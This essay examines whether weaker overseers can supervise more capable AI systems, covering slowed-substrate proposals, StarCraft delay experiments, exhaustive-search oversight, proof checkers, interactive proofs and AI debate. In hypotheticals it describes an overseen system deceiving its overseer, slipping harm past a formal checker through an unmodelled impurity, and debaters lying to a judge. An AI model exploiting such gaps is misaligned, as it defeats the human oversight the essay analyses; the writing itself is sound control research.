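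Egan's comparison draws on a result by Alan Turing, who in 1936 described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a fixed table of rules. A *universal* Turing machine can do the work of any other Turing machine once it has that machine's rules on its tape. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which nearly all computer scientists accept, a universal machine can carry out any mechanical procedure. Its rules are simple enough to follow by hand, so a person with pencil and paper can run any program.

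The paper is essential because a closed, deterministic system with a fixed amount of memory eventually repeats itself. Closed means that it gets nothing from outside, and deterministic means that its present state fixes its next one. With n bits of memory, it has at most 2ⁿ possible states, so after at most 2ⁿ steps it must return to an earlier state, and from then on it goes round the same loop forever. A system with 20 bits has 1,048,576 states, so at a million steps a second it starts to repeat itself within about a second. This is a precise form of Vinge's worry that an immortal human mind would turn into a tape loop.

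The loop isn't a practical danger, though. A memory of 100 bits, which holds about 12 characters of ordinary text, has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ states. At a million steps a second, the system could run for three million times the age of the universe before it had to repeat itself. An overseer has far more memory than that, and it isn't a closed system, because it keeps receiving new proposals. It will run out of room for its work long before it runs out of states. For example, the 100-bit system can't store a 200-bit number, however long it runs.

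External memory removes this limit. Each extra bit in a notebook doubles the number of possible states, so an overseer that can always add another page has no fixed maximum number of states. Some participants in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* object that people never have infinite memory, so they never become truly universal. Another answers that we can create memory as we need it. That seems good enough for oversight, since the overseer needs only enough memory for the decision it is making.

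A harder objection is that the overseer still has to take in the notebook a little at a time. *Are Human Brains Universal?* concedes that a system with a larger working memory might learn abstractions too large to fit in a human brain. A Turing machine doesn't have this problem, since it reads one symbol at a time and needn't understand any of them. The theory of computation doesn't show whether an overseer can understand every large idea in small enough pieces.

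### Keeping a long calculation accurate

Longer thinking also creates more chances for mistakes. Suppose a worker makes one error per 1,000 steps and any error spoils the result. The chance of completing 10,000 steps without an error is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.0045%, which is roughly one attempt in 22,000. Simply allowing more steps lowers that chance further.

Now suppose three workers do each step independently and adopt the majority's answer before moving to the next. A step goes wrong only if at least two of them make an error. The chance of this is 3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³, or about three in a million. The chance that all 10,000 steps succeed rises from almost zero to about 97%. One worker could get the same result by doing each step three times, if the attempts were independent.

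Longer calculations need more votes, but not many more. A million-step calculation would succeed only about 5% of the time with three workers voting, but about 99% of the time with five. An unreliable mind can therefore carry out very long chains of thought, which is one of the better reasons to think extra time can help a lot.

The calculation depends heavily on the errors being independent. Suppose one error in ten comes from an ambiguity that misleads all the workers in the same way. Three workers would then complete 10,000 steps correctly only 36% of the time, and no number of extra workers could raise this above 37%. Copies of one AI model may well share errors like this. Voting also corrects only mistakes in carrying out the steps. If the procedure is wrong, the workers will follow it accurately and reach the wrong answer.

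### Twenty poodles

Bostrom's 1997 thought experiment about poodles shows what a mind can and can't gain from following instructions. Trainers first teach twenty dogs the basic operations of a Turing machine. Each dog sees colored lights as input and gives its output by pushing with a paw. The trainers then upload the dogs' brains onto an enormous computer, where the dogs run back and forth along a virtual tape with their instructions written on one side.

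Any one dog would eventually get bored and make mistakes, but twenty are unlikely to get bored at the same moment. The machine therefore uses the answer that most of the dogs gave, and gives a virtual electric shock to any dog that disagrees. Together, the dogs would perform feats of genius, whether the program they carry out is a general algorithm for intelligence or a simulation of a human genius's brain.

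Like Yudkowsky, Finney thought the genius would belong to the program, so fast dogs could create a superintelligence without being one. Bostrom agreed that only the whole system would be superintelligent.

An overseer in the dogs' position would be no use, because carrying out a stronger mind's steps isn't the same as understanding or judging them. Suppose the overseer of the drug laboratory gets a copy of the program of the system it oversees and spends its 100 hours carrying out the steps by hand. It ends up with the system's proposal, which it would have received anyway, and still doesn't know whether the compound damages the liver. If the system was planning to deceive it, the overseer has worked through the deception without noticing.

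Finney also thought that Bostrom had assumed the hard part, since somebody has to write the program. Bostrom responded with the bold hypothesis that someone of normal intelligence who knows the basics of programming could learn to program a superintelligence in under a week, if given an arbitrarily powerful computer. The person might use a very simple and wasteful method, such as simulating evolution.

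A year earlier, Finney had asked the mailing list a similar question about an infinitely fast computer, and he was more skeptical than the few people who answered. He imagined using it to run Tierra, a program in which small pieces of code compete to reproduce. The result might be a vast tangle that would take years to study. It could even contain human-level minds talking to one another in fragments of code, and the programmer couldn't tell where one mind ended and the next began. This is speculation, but it bears on oversight because someone with unlimited computing power might create a mind and still be unable to read it.

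Turing's result therefore shows that a general overseer can *run* any line of thought, while the threshold argument requires that it can also *understand* it. One of Deutsch's defenders in the online discussion points out that Deutsch doesn't confuse the two. His answer to Rees treats speed and memory separately from what we can explain.

A participant in the same discussion gives an example from his own education. In kindergarten he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic, the algebra of true and false, so in principle he could have done any computation. But he would have had no idea why he was doing it, and he couldn't have grasped what group theory, a branch of abstract algebra, implies for semiconductors. By early high school he could probably have followed the explanation with some extra effort. The example partly supports both sides, because the child did eventually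 become able to understand, but he had teachers and a growing brain as well as ten more years.

### Concepts that might stay out of reach

Bostrom's view of quality superintelligence can be reconciled with Deutsch's. As *Superintelligence 5* summarises it, Bostrom's claim is about what people can't do in practice, while Deutsch's is about what they can do in principle. They could both be right about a concept that would take people a billion years to form. But an overseer has to form the concept before approving the next action, and even with a million-fold speed advantage, that would take a thousand years.

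The philosopher Colin McGinn goes further and thinks some answers are beyond our reach in principle. He calls a kind of mind "cognitively closed" to something if its ways of forming concepts can't lead it to understand that thing. His main example is how brains produce consciousness. Closer to Truth's *McGinn’s Ultimate Mystery (Mysterianism)*, a summary that McGinn verified in June 2026, says he considers the link between mind and brain real but forever beyond human understanding. He also distinguishes how hard a problem is in itself from how hard it is for us, so we could be unable to grasp even a fairly simple answer.

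Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, explain how McGinn's position differs from a belief in the supernatural. McGinn thinks that consciousness has an ordinary scientific explanation, but that we can't understand it, for much the same reason that a dog can't understand electrons. Deutsch's answer to Rees doesn't address this possibility. If McGinn is right that even one concept is beyond us in this way, unlimited time isn't enough for every problem, although it might still be enough for problems in chemistry.

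Vlerick and Boudry don't think McGinn has shown this. They distinguish between being unable to produce a true theory and being unable to grasp it intuitively. In quantum mechanics, for example, a particle can be in a superposition of two places. Perhaps nobody can picture this, but physicists can use Schrödinger's equation to describe how particles behave. McGinn's evidence is mostly that the mind–body problem leaves us bewildered. At best, this shows that we would find the true theory hard to grasp, just as people once found it absurd that the earth moves.

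This seems a good reply to McGinn's argument, but it doesn't refute his conclusion. Vlerick and Boudry say they haven't shown that the human mind is open to everything. *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism* (2017) defends McGinn against a different critic, Kriegel.

Boudry and Vlerick are more optimistic in another paper. They find no good reason to suspect an outer limit to human comprehension, because scientists extend their minds with tools and ways of thinking that they can combine without end. Boudry (2023) distinguishes the limits of an unaided brain from those of a brain with such aids. He puts the burden on pessimists to show, for every supposed mystery, that no possible combination of aids would bring us closer to a solution.

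Pessimists could hardly meet that demand, since they would have to survey every aid anyone might invent. It may be a reasonable demand in a dispute about the future of science, where optimism does little harm and encourages people to keep trying. But in a laboratory that could poison a city, the burden of proof is on whoever says the overseer understands enough to approve the next reaction.

Vlerick and Boudry's distinction is still useful to an overseer, because it shows that judging an action doesn't always require an intuitive grasp of it. A physicist who can't picture a superposition still knows what the symbols stand for and can compare the equation's predictions with measurements, unlike Bostrom's poodles, which follow rules without understanding. The drug laboratory's overseer could likewise test a theory of liver damage too complicated for anyone to grasp as a whole. If the theory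 had correctly predicted the effects of several hundred compounds, the overseer would have some reason to trust it about the next one. But the overseer would need honest test results and would have to watch for compounds unlike any in the tests.

### Checkers that aren't general intelligences

Proof checkers, which are programs that verify mathematical proofs, show that a supervisor without general intelligence can supervise a general intelligence. A mathematician or an AI system states a theorem in a formal language and writes the proof as a series of small steps. The checker compares each step with a fixed list of permitted rules. For example, one rule permits the step "Q" once "P" and "if P then Q" are both established. The checker accepts the proof if every step follows a rule and the last line is the theorem, and otherwise rejects it.

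The checker works without understanding the theorem and couldn't have found the proof. A system far beyond human mathematicians might have found it using concepts that no person has, but that doesn't affect the check, and neither do flattery or clever presentation. As long as the rules are sound and the checker has no bugs, even a brilliant system can't get a false theorem past it.

Some checkers are simpler still. A relief valve enforces a single limit by opening when the pressure in a reactor gets too high. It works however intelligent the operator is and whatever the operator's reasons are, provided that the operator can't tamper with it. So the third step of the argument is too strong. An overseer doesn't always need to form the concepts behind an action, because measuring a property of the action may be enough.

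These checkers verify only what somebody has specified. Suppose a chemical reactor must stay below 80°C. The overseen system writes new control software and proves that, in a mathematical model of the reactor, the temperature never reaches that limit. The checker accepts the proof. But the model omits an impurity that explodes at 60°C, and the proof doesn't cover whether the product is poisonous. A system trying to cause harm can use the impurity to cause an explosion while keeping the reactor below 80°C.

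Somebody had to choose the temperature limit and decide what to put in the model, and general intelligence seems hardest to replace in those tasks. Defenders of the argument could therefore narrow their claim to say that only a general intelligence can notice dangers nobody has specified. This narrower claim is much more plausible, but unproven.

The narrower claim also affects when an overseer needs its time. Chemists could spend years working out which impurities matter and adding them to the model before the system starts work. The checker could then verify each new version of the control software in minutes. But if the system discovers a reaction the chemists never considered, the checker will keep enforcing the old model, and someone has to notice that the model no longer describes the reactor.

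## If the stronger system is slowed, can a weaker one check everything it might do?

A proof checker or a relief valve enforces only the limits somebody has already set. Leong instead wants an overseer that would go through everything the overseen system could do between one action and the next, and veto whatever led to disaster. He developed the idea in three posts between 2024 and early 2026. The first proposed slowing the overseen system down, and the second tried out the effect of slowness in a computer game. The third argued that a fast enough overseer could check everything, because the number of possible actions is finite.

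### Slowing a capable mind

The proposal starts from the idea that a slower mind needn't think any worse. In the second post, *AI alignment via slow substrates early empirical results*, Leong imagines slowing all the chemistry in Einstein's brain so that he takes 40 years instead of 10 to produce the theory of relativity. The theory would be just as good, and anyone following his work would have four times as long to think about each step.

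Leong originally wanted hardware that nobody could speed up past a certain point, such as computers that calculate through reactions between DNA molecules. A reader suggested it would be easier to slow down ordinary computers. Leong agreed this might be a good way to test the idea, but he wasn't sure even old computers would be slow enough, since calculators from the 1960s can multiply faster than any person. A more efficient program could also undo much of the slowing, because the speed of a mind depends on its program as well as its hardware.

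He sees slowing a system as a way to give an overseer time to judge what it does. He expects that a sufficiently capable system would eventually get out of the control of people who relied on slow hardware alone. He also hoped that, in amplification, a single overseer with more time relative to the system could replace a large group of copies. This would avoid having to combine the copies, and Yudkowsky had doubted that a large group of them would stay trustworthy even if each copy was.

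### The StarCraft II test

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players gather resources, build bases and fight at the same time, without taking turns. *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (Ma, Mi and colleagues, 2023) presents a version that language models can play. A program describes the game's state in text, and the model chooses broad actions such as training workers or constructing a building. Scripts handle the detailed movements. The model's choices go into a queue, so its side keeps acting for a while even if the next response is late.

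When Ma and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 against the fifth of the game's ten built-in difficulty levels, it won 11 of 20 games. According to Leong, the game paused in those tests until the model responded. When he kept the game running while the model produced its response, its win rate against the same opponent fell from about 50% to zero. He therefore switched to the easiest opponent and added various delays to the model's average response time of 6.15 seconds, running ten games at each setting.

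| Added delay | Time per response | Games won out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.2 seconds | 10 |
| 100% | 12.3 seconds | 10 |
| 200% | 18.5 seconds | 9 |
| 300% | 24.6 seconds | 7 |
| 400% | 30.8 seconds | 2 |
| 500% | 36.9 seconds | 0 |

The model could take three times as long to respond and still win almost as often, but when it took six times as long, it lost every game. Ten games per setting are too few to show exactly where the decline begins. Seven wins out of ten, for example, are compatible with a true win rate between about 35% and 93%. But chance can't plausibly explain a fall from ten wins to none.

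Leong thinks that GPT-3.5 made good decisions throughout and lost because it reacted too slowly. But its decisions look worse in one of his logs. Nearly 14 minutes into a game, the model had 12,120 minerals to spend and an army made up entirely of workers, yet it classified the game as still in its early stage. The delay still caused the losses, since the same model won every game without it, but a better strategist might have coped with a much longer delay.

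A reader of *AI alignment via slow substrates early empirical results* made the related objection that GPT-3.5 had never learned to play slowly. A player who can act only rarely should rely on automatic defences and a strong economy, whereas a fast one can direct individual soldiers. The reader therefore considered the decline "partially illusory", and warned that such tests make slowed systems look less capable, and so safer, than they are. A fairer test would train players from scratch at many speeds, on a game as simple as Pong.

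Leong replied that future models might reason their way to a better strategy once they noticed they were too slow. That seems likely, but it supports the reader's objection, because a system that adapts to being slow will lose less of its ability than GPT-3.5 did.

Newer models also do badly when the game doesn't wait for them. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6.1-sol, a language model that takes about 19 seconds to respond, with Jev, a decision model that takes about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol outscored Jev in five of six types of game when the games paused for each response. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51.

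Speed isn't enough either. All ten decision models that Pan and colleagues tested respond in under a second, but their averages ranged from 1.65 to 16.62. In *Orak* (2025), three models had perfect scores in an easy StarCraft game when the game paused. When it ran live, only GPT-4o kept its perfect score, although GPT-4o-mini responded faster. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (2025) describes a similar trade-off between speed and quality in financial trading, where a fast trader can exploit a price difference before a slower one reacts.

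These results show that a fast, weak player can beat a slow, strong one when both have to keep up with events. They don't test oversight, because no player had to judge whether another player's proposed action was safe. The easiest StarCraft opponent beat GPT-3.5 by destroying its base, which didn't require understanding GPT-3.5's plans. An overseer in the drug laboratory has to understand a proposal well enough to approve or reject it, and the system it oversees loses nothing by thinking slowly if the laboratory waits for it.

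A slow system can also improve or build a fast one. In a second experiment, Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failures between games and write instructions for it. Jev's average rose from 13.51 to 24.19, with no help from the slower model during play. Similarly, if the overseen system takes a month to write control software for a reactor, the software will still run at full speed. Slowing a system gives people more time to check its work before they approve it, but no more time to react once that work is in use.

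### The finite game argument

In early 2026, Leong argued that a weaker overseer with a large enough speed advantage could prevent disasters no matter how intelligent the overseen system was. He starts from the Bekenstein bound, a result in physics showing that a limited region of space with a limited amount of energy can be in only a finite number of distinguishable states. He acknowledges that a region the size of the earth has far too many states for any computer to list.

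He therefore groups the states by what matters to people. For example, "everyone is dead" and "not everyone is dead" divide all possible states of the world into two groups. He thinks the ways of getting from one group to the other also fall into a limited number of kinds, since they have to work through chemistry, biology, computing, mechanics, electromagnetism or nuclear physics. An overseer with enough time could go through them all.

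In Leong's view, greater intelligence wouldn't help a system avoid this check, because it lets the system find an action sooner but doesn't create new possibilities. Suppose a system has 50,000 possible actions and chooses number 7,493 by reasoning that the overseer can't follow. The overseer can still examine all 50,000, including that one. Leong compares the overseer to a guard outside a room with one door and one window, who can watch both without understanding the plans of the genius inside.

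His conclusion is limited to vetoing recognisable disasters. The overseer wouldn't make the system pursue good aims, and it might miss gradual harms, such as a slow change in what people want. Leong would leave those to other methods. Even so, the conclusion depends on several large assumptions:

- The overseer is a general intelligence, and can learn whatever the task requires.
- Known physics covers everything that could cause a disaster on a human scale.
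- All the system's effects on the outside world pass through the overseer first.
- The overseer can finish its search between actions, and has enough time left to do something about what it finds.
- The overseer can recognise a disaster and the steps that lead to one, and wants to prevent it.

Leong thinks the assumptions about physics, speed and recognition are the most likely to fail. He also admits that he doesn't know how many kinds of disaster there are, or whether an overseer could list them in practice.

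A finite number of possibilities may still be too many for a weaker system to check. Chess has a finite number of positions, and every game is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, yet nobody has worked out which result perfect play leads to. Takizawa (2023) points out in *Othello is Solved* that even programs that play chess far better than any person can't solve the game. Even when outcomes are easy to sort into a few groups, finding out which group an action leads to can take an enormous amount of work.

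### How far ahead a search can look

The amount of work depends mainly on how many options there are at each step. If there are b options, there are b × b sequences of two steps, and bᵈ sequences of d steps. An overseer that can perform N operations, and spends one on each sequence, can therefore look ahead

d = log N / log b

steps. Leong uses the example of 10¹⁸ operations. The table shows how far they reach, and how much an overseer gains by running a thousand times faster.

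| Options per step | Steps ahead with 10¹⁸ operations | Steps ahead with 10²¹ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.8 | 69.8 |
| 10 | 18 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 7 |
| 50,000 | 3.8 | 4.5 |

Speed helps so little because each further step multiplies the work by the number of options. With two options, a thousandfold speed-up adds about ten steps. With 50,000 options, it adds less than one step, because a full step requires a 50,000-fold speed-up.

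Leong therefore recommends making each action as small as possible. The system would output one binary digit at a time, with only two options at each step, so the overseer could look 60 steps ahead. But a choice among 50,000 options contains as much information as 15.6 binary choices, so those 60 small steps cover the same amount of output as 3.8 large ones. Small steps give the overseer more opportunities to stop the system, but they don't let it look further ahead in the output.

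At eight binary digits per character, sixty digits are only enough to write the word "ethanol". A sceptical reader asked Leong how many it would take to pick up a coffee cup. Just writing "pick up this coffee cup" takes 184, about three times as many as the overseer can search. The calculation also assumes that judging what a sequence would do takes one operation, when it takes far more. If it takes a million, the overseer can look only 40 binary steps ahead, or between two and three of the large steps.

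But a good search doesn't need to follow every sequence. Othello, a board game, has about ten possible moves per position and lasts about 58 moves, which makes roughly 10⁵⁸ possible games. A program that followed every line of play could look only 18 moves ahead with 10¹⁸ operations. Takizawa's program, however, needed to examine only about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ of the roughly 10²⁸ possible positions to prove that perfect play leads to a draw.

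It managed this by skipping most of the game. Once the program has found a reply that defeats a move, it needn't look at the other replies. Takizawa also used estimates of how positions would turn out to decide which ones to solve exactly. This is encouraging for Leong, because a clever search can look much further than the formula suggests. However, the program could skip positions safely because the rules of Othello settle exactly who has won. An overseer that skips a line of action because it looks harmless is relying on its own judgment, which is worse than that of the system it oversees.

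The overseer can also avoid much of the search by asking for complete plans. If the laboratory system can choose from 1,000 chemicals at each of 100 steps, there are 10³⁰⁰ possible recipes, but the overseer has to judge only the complete recipe the system submits. The overseer still needs to consider what could happen after the recipe, mainly because a later veto may come too late. If it approves a reaction that will overheat and explode unless someone adds a coolant an hour later, refusing every later action won't prevent the explosion.

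Checking everything the system *might* do raises a further problem, because almost any harmless action could lead to something terrible. Buying an ordinary solvent could be the first step towards making a medicine or a poison. An overseer that vetoed every action that could lead to disaster would stop the laboratory's work, so it has to estimate what the system will actually go on to do.

In his reply to a critic, Leong assumes that a weaker system can check everything a slowed, stronger one might do. He describes a message whose opening words make a dangerous ending likely, and suggests that the overseer would give that ending a high probability and prepare for it. That's sensible when the opening is so suggestive, but it requires the overseer to predict what a more capable mind will do, which the exhaustive search was supposed to make unnecessary.

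### Knowing what an action would do

An overseer could list every compound the laboratory can make without knowing which ones damage the liver. To find out, it needs a model of the world, meaning a way to work out what each action would cause. In Othello, the rules provide this, because they determine which pieces each move turns over and a move has no other effects. Nobody has a similar set of rules for predicting what a compound will do to the human body.

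Errors in the model build up over a long search. If the model is right 99% of the time at each step and its errors are independent, it gets 60 steps in a row right only 55% of the time, and searching more sequences doesn't improve those odds.

The model also has to include the right things. *Real is rich* uses a chess match to show how hard this is. A player can win by finding a good move, but also by annoying the opponent, bribing the referee or moving a piece when nobody is looking. A search of every legal move would miss these other methods. Leong would have the overseer track whichever features of the world matter for a possible disaster. But the chemists in the previous section left an explosive impurity out of their model because they didn't know it mattered, and searching the same model for longer wouldn't have revealed it.

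The physics that Leong relies on doesn't solve this problem. He reasonably argues that known physics is nearly complete for human-scale disasters, since nobody needs a theory of quantum gravity to make a pathogen. But physicists already know the basic laws governing the atoms in a drug, and drug companies still have to test drugs on patients because they can't calculate all the effects. The gap in the overseer's knowledge is usually what those laws imply in a particular case.

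### Thinking time and clock time

Some of that knowledge can come only from experiments, which take the same amount of time however fast the overseer thinks. Suppose the overseer suspects that a compound causes liver damage within three weeks. If the stronger system proposes one action a month, the overseer can test the compound on animals before deciding. If the system proposes one an hour, it will make about 500 more proposals before the result comes in.

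Physical countermeasures have the same limitation. Leong estimates that fixing software takes minutes, manufacturing something takes days, and coordinating institutions takes weeks. He therefore requires both enough computation per action for the overseer to finish its search and, separately, enough elapsed time for it to respond. An overseer with 10¹⁸ operations per action can search equally far whether the actions come a month or a nanosecond apart, but a nanosecond is too short to respond to what it finds.

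This is the best argument for slowing the overseen system instead of only speeding up the overseer. One critic objected that some catastrophes happen almost instantly, so the overseer couldn't step in even with a month between actions. Leong replied that the overseer would judge each action before it took effect, so it wouldn't need to react faster than the consequences. This is right as long as the overseer judges correctly. If it mistakenly approves an action that causes a disaster within a minute, having a month before the next action is of little use.

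A system that acts only once a month does much less work. Leong thinks it would still be extremely valuable, since society takes years to absorb a major discovery anyway. One of his examples is Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which other mathematicians needed years to verify. But if experts needed years to check an honest proof by another person, a month per action may be too short for human overseers. This is partly why Leong relies on fast AI overseers, though they would still have to wait for experiments.

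### Recognising a disaster on the list

Even an overseer with plenty of time and an accurate list may not understand what is on it. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article in the online reference work Arbital, gives the example of someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. Running cold river water over the surfaces would make sense to them, but a sketch of an air conditioner wouldn't, because they don't know the facts that explain why it works.

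That person could, in principle, draw every possible black-and-white picture on a grid of 100 by 100 squares. The number of pictures is finite, and one of them is a sketch we would recognise as an air conditioner. They would move on to the next picture without knowing what this one showed. So Leong is right that the stronger mind's idea is already on the list, but the overseer could find it there and still not know what the idea does.

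How often this matters depends on the task. *Strong uncontainability* points out that even a brilliant mind can't do anything surprising in a formal game of tic-tac-toe. But it also claims that people in the 10th century couldn't have verified the best solutions modern science would produce for most real-world problems. They could often have tried a solution to see whether it worked, for example by feeling the cold air from an air conditioner. But an overseer can't try an action to find out whether it causes a disaster.

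The overseer could instead refuse everything it doesn't understand. That would prevent many disasters, but it would also rule out the air conditioner. The more capable the overseen system is, the more of its useful proposals the overseer would have to reject, and those proposals are the main reason to run the system.

Leong accepts that a chimpanzee's list of the ways people might wipe out chimpanzees would have gaps the chimpanzee couldn't detect. He answers that an overseer above the threshold of general intelligence could spend centuries of thinking time between the stronger system's actions doing research and improving itself. The 11th-century reader might work out refrigeration, given enough time and the chance to experiment.

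But the reader would first need a reason to study refrigeration, and the sketch doesn't provide one. An overseer with centuries to study must also choose its subjects without knowing which missing idea makes the next proposal dangerous. Leong thinks a large enough speed advantage could plausibly close such gaps, but he says he can't prove it and calls this "the central crux" of his argument. The finite number of actions doesn't help settle the question, because the overseer can have the dangerous action on its list and still approve it.

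## What can a weak checker establish about a stronger mind in theory?

Leong's overseer works alone, using its extra time to work out what a proposal would do. But an overseer could also demand a proof from the overseen system, question it, or have another AI system look for mistakes in its work. Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems need, has exact results about how much a weak checker can learn in these ways. Some of these results are surprisingly strong, and they don't require a fast checker.

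### Finding an answer and checking it

Factoring shows how much less work it can take to check an answer than to find one. If a number is the product of two 300-digit primes, trying every possible factor could take about 10³⁰⁰ divisions. Faster methods exist, but no known method would finish in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. Multiplying the two primes by hand to check the answer takes 300 × 300 = 90,000 single-digit multiplications, ignoring the additions, or about 25 hours at one per second. The checker's advantage grows with longer numbers. With 600-digit primes, the long multiplication takes four times as many steps, while trying every factor takes 10³⁰⁰ times as many.

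Complexity theorists count a procedure as efficient if its number of steps is *polynomial*, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size n, such as n². For n = 100, n² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ, which isn't polynomial, is about 10³⁰. The class *P* contains the yes-or-no questions that an efficient procedure can answer. The class *NP* contains those for which every "yes" has a proof that an efficient procedure can check. One example is whether a number has a factor below a given limit, since the factor itself is the proof. Most researchers think that NP contains questions outside P, but nobody has proved it.

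*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) compares P to tasks that people can demonstrate, and NP to tasks that they can judge but not demonstrate, such as a robot's backflip.

A question in NP is guaranteed to have a short proof only when the answer is "yes". Suppose a laboratory has 60 reagents and a set of rules that determines whether any given mixture explodes. Someone can prove that some mixture explodes by naming it, but the claim that none explodes covers 2⁶⁰ mixtures, more than a billion billion, and may have no short proof. An overseer usually wants to establish this second kind of claim, that a plan contains no danger.

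### Questioning the stronger mind

A checker can establish more by asking questions. Suppose a colour-blind man holds two balls that look identical to him, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. He puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks her whether he did. If the friend can see a difference, she answers correctly every time. If the balls are identical, she can only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or less than one in a million.

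The man could have stared at the balls for a thousand years without learning that his friend can tell them apart, but the 20 rounds take a few minutes. They don't show him which ball is red, and she might be relying on a scratch rather than the color. The test also fails if she can see the coin. And if she wanted to hide the difference, she could answer at random, so a failed test doesn't show that the balls are the same. An overseer can use tests like this to confirm a claim when the stronger system cooperates, but not to uncover something the system is hiding.

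The test is an *interactive proof*, in which a weak *verifier* questions a powerful *prover* it doesn't trust. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but no prover, however clever, has more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

The best-known result about interactive proofs is the theorem IP = PSPACE, which Adi Shamir published in 1992. PSPACE contains every question that a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is who wins a board game with a limited number of moves if both sides play perfectly. According to the theorem, an efficient verifier can check the answer to any such question by exchanging messages with a prover.

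*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the theorem assumes a prover with unlimited computing power. The verifier's protection against lies holds against provers of any strength. But real AI systems have limited computing power, so one might know the right answer and still be unable to prove it in this way.

The method behind the theorem turns a question into algebra. Two different polynomials of degree 100 can agree at no more than 100 points. If the verifier compares them at a point picked at random from a million, a false claim that they are the same has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing. The full procedure is a long series of such checks, and the verifier needs the exact rules of the computation to set them up.

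Nobody can write down exact algebraic rules for human judgement, such as whether a careful toxicologist would consider a study flawed. Brown-Cohen and his coauthors therefore treat human judgement as a *black box*, meaning that a computation can get answers from it but can't see how they were reached. IP = PSPACE is no longer true when computations can consult a black box.

A single prover may still be enough in some cases, but not in all. Suppose a verdict depends on a million human judgements, and the prover reports what each would be. If one wrong report could change the verdict, the verifier has to check every report. Because of cases like this, no interactive proof can handle every computation that consults a black box. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites a proof of this by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan.

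But suppose the verdict would stay the same even if up to 1% of the reports were wrong. To change it, a prover would have to falsify more than 10,000 reports, and 500 random checks would miss all the false ones less than 0.7% of the time. Chen and colleagues construct interactive proofs for such *robust* computations. It is harder to confirm that the prover asked the right questions, because later questions may depend on earlier answers.

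Chen and colleagues think it natural to assume robustness when human judgement is involved, because people make mistakes and a verdict that one mistake can overturn doesn't mean much. That assumption is reasonable for a question such as whether most studies support a drug, but less so for safety, where one true report of a lethal interaction should outweigh any number of reassuring ones.

### Letting two systems argue

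Irving and colleagues proposed adding a second AI system. In their method, called debate, two systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. One side wins only if the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. They compare the judge to a novice at the board game Go, who can't tell whether a champion's move is good but can watch two champions play on from it and count the score at the end.

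Suppose an argument has six stages, with ten possible statements at each. There are a million possible lines of argument, but the judge follows only one line of six statements. This line is evidence about the others because the two sides chose the best statement they could find at each stage. "AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. One side suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Neither side mentions Bali's beaches, because the choice now depends on the passport.

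If both debaters play perfectly, an efficient judge can settle any question in PSPACE. Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. There are 172 primes up to 1,024, with 97 in the lower half of the range and 75 in the upper half. A debater that claims there are 173 must also give a count for each half, and at least one of those counts must be wrong. Its opponent picks a half with a wrong count, and the debater has to divide that half again. After ten halvings they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. A dispute over the number of primes up to 2¹⁰⁰, a 31-digit number, would take only 100 halvings.

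Unlike IP = PSPACE, this result still holds if the computation consults a black box. The judge only has to ask the black box one small question at the end of the debate.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge needs to read very little of a debate. Suppose the disputed answer comes from a computation with 2²⁰ simple logical steps, about a million. One debater writes down the result of every step, and the other points to a step that it says is wrong. The judge reads 20 binary digits to identify that step. Three more digits give the step's result and its two inputs, which is enough to check it. In general, for a computation with s steps, the judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 digits.

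The table compares this with a judge who works alone and checks one step per second.

| Steps in the computation | Time to check every step alone | Digits read in a debate |
|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁰ (about a thousand) | 17 minutes | 13 |
| 2²⁰ (about a million) | 12 days | 23 |
| 2³⁰ (about a billion) | 34 years | 33 |
| 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) | 35,000 years | 43 |

A judge who ran a million times faster could check the trillion steps alone in about 13 days. The debate saves far more time than that speedup, as long as the other debater reliably finds the mistake. The theorem guarantees this by assuming that both debaters are all-powerful.

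For real debaters, Irving and colleagues rely on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a particular setting. Their argument also requires the two debaters to be about equally strong, since a much stronger one might tell lies that its opponent can't refute.

Irving and colleagues suggest that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities limit what a debate can achieve, but they don't know whether people are above it. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. They may also struggle to judge steps involving unfamiliar ideas, although this is sometimes possible. For example, someone who knows no category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, can still accept that a "free functor" is unique if told that it is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and that forgetful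 functors and left adjoints are unique. This is a weaker form of understanding than Deutsch had in mind, but it may be enough to judge a debate.

### When the debaters can't search forever

An honest debater with limited computing power might lose because refuting a lie would take too long. Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2023, is meant to prevent this. One system writes out its complete reasoning, the other points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks that step. The honest side needs only a polynomial amount of computing to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the reasoning.

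One of their examples is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The first system leaves out a study because of a flaw in its methods and predicts that 75% of people would agree about the flaw. If the second system disputes this, the judge puts the question to human raters. The first system wins if the share that agrees is close enough to 75%.

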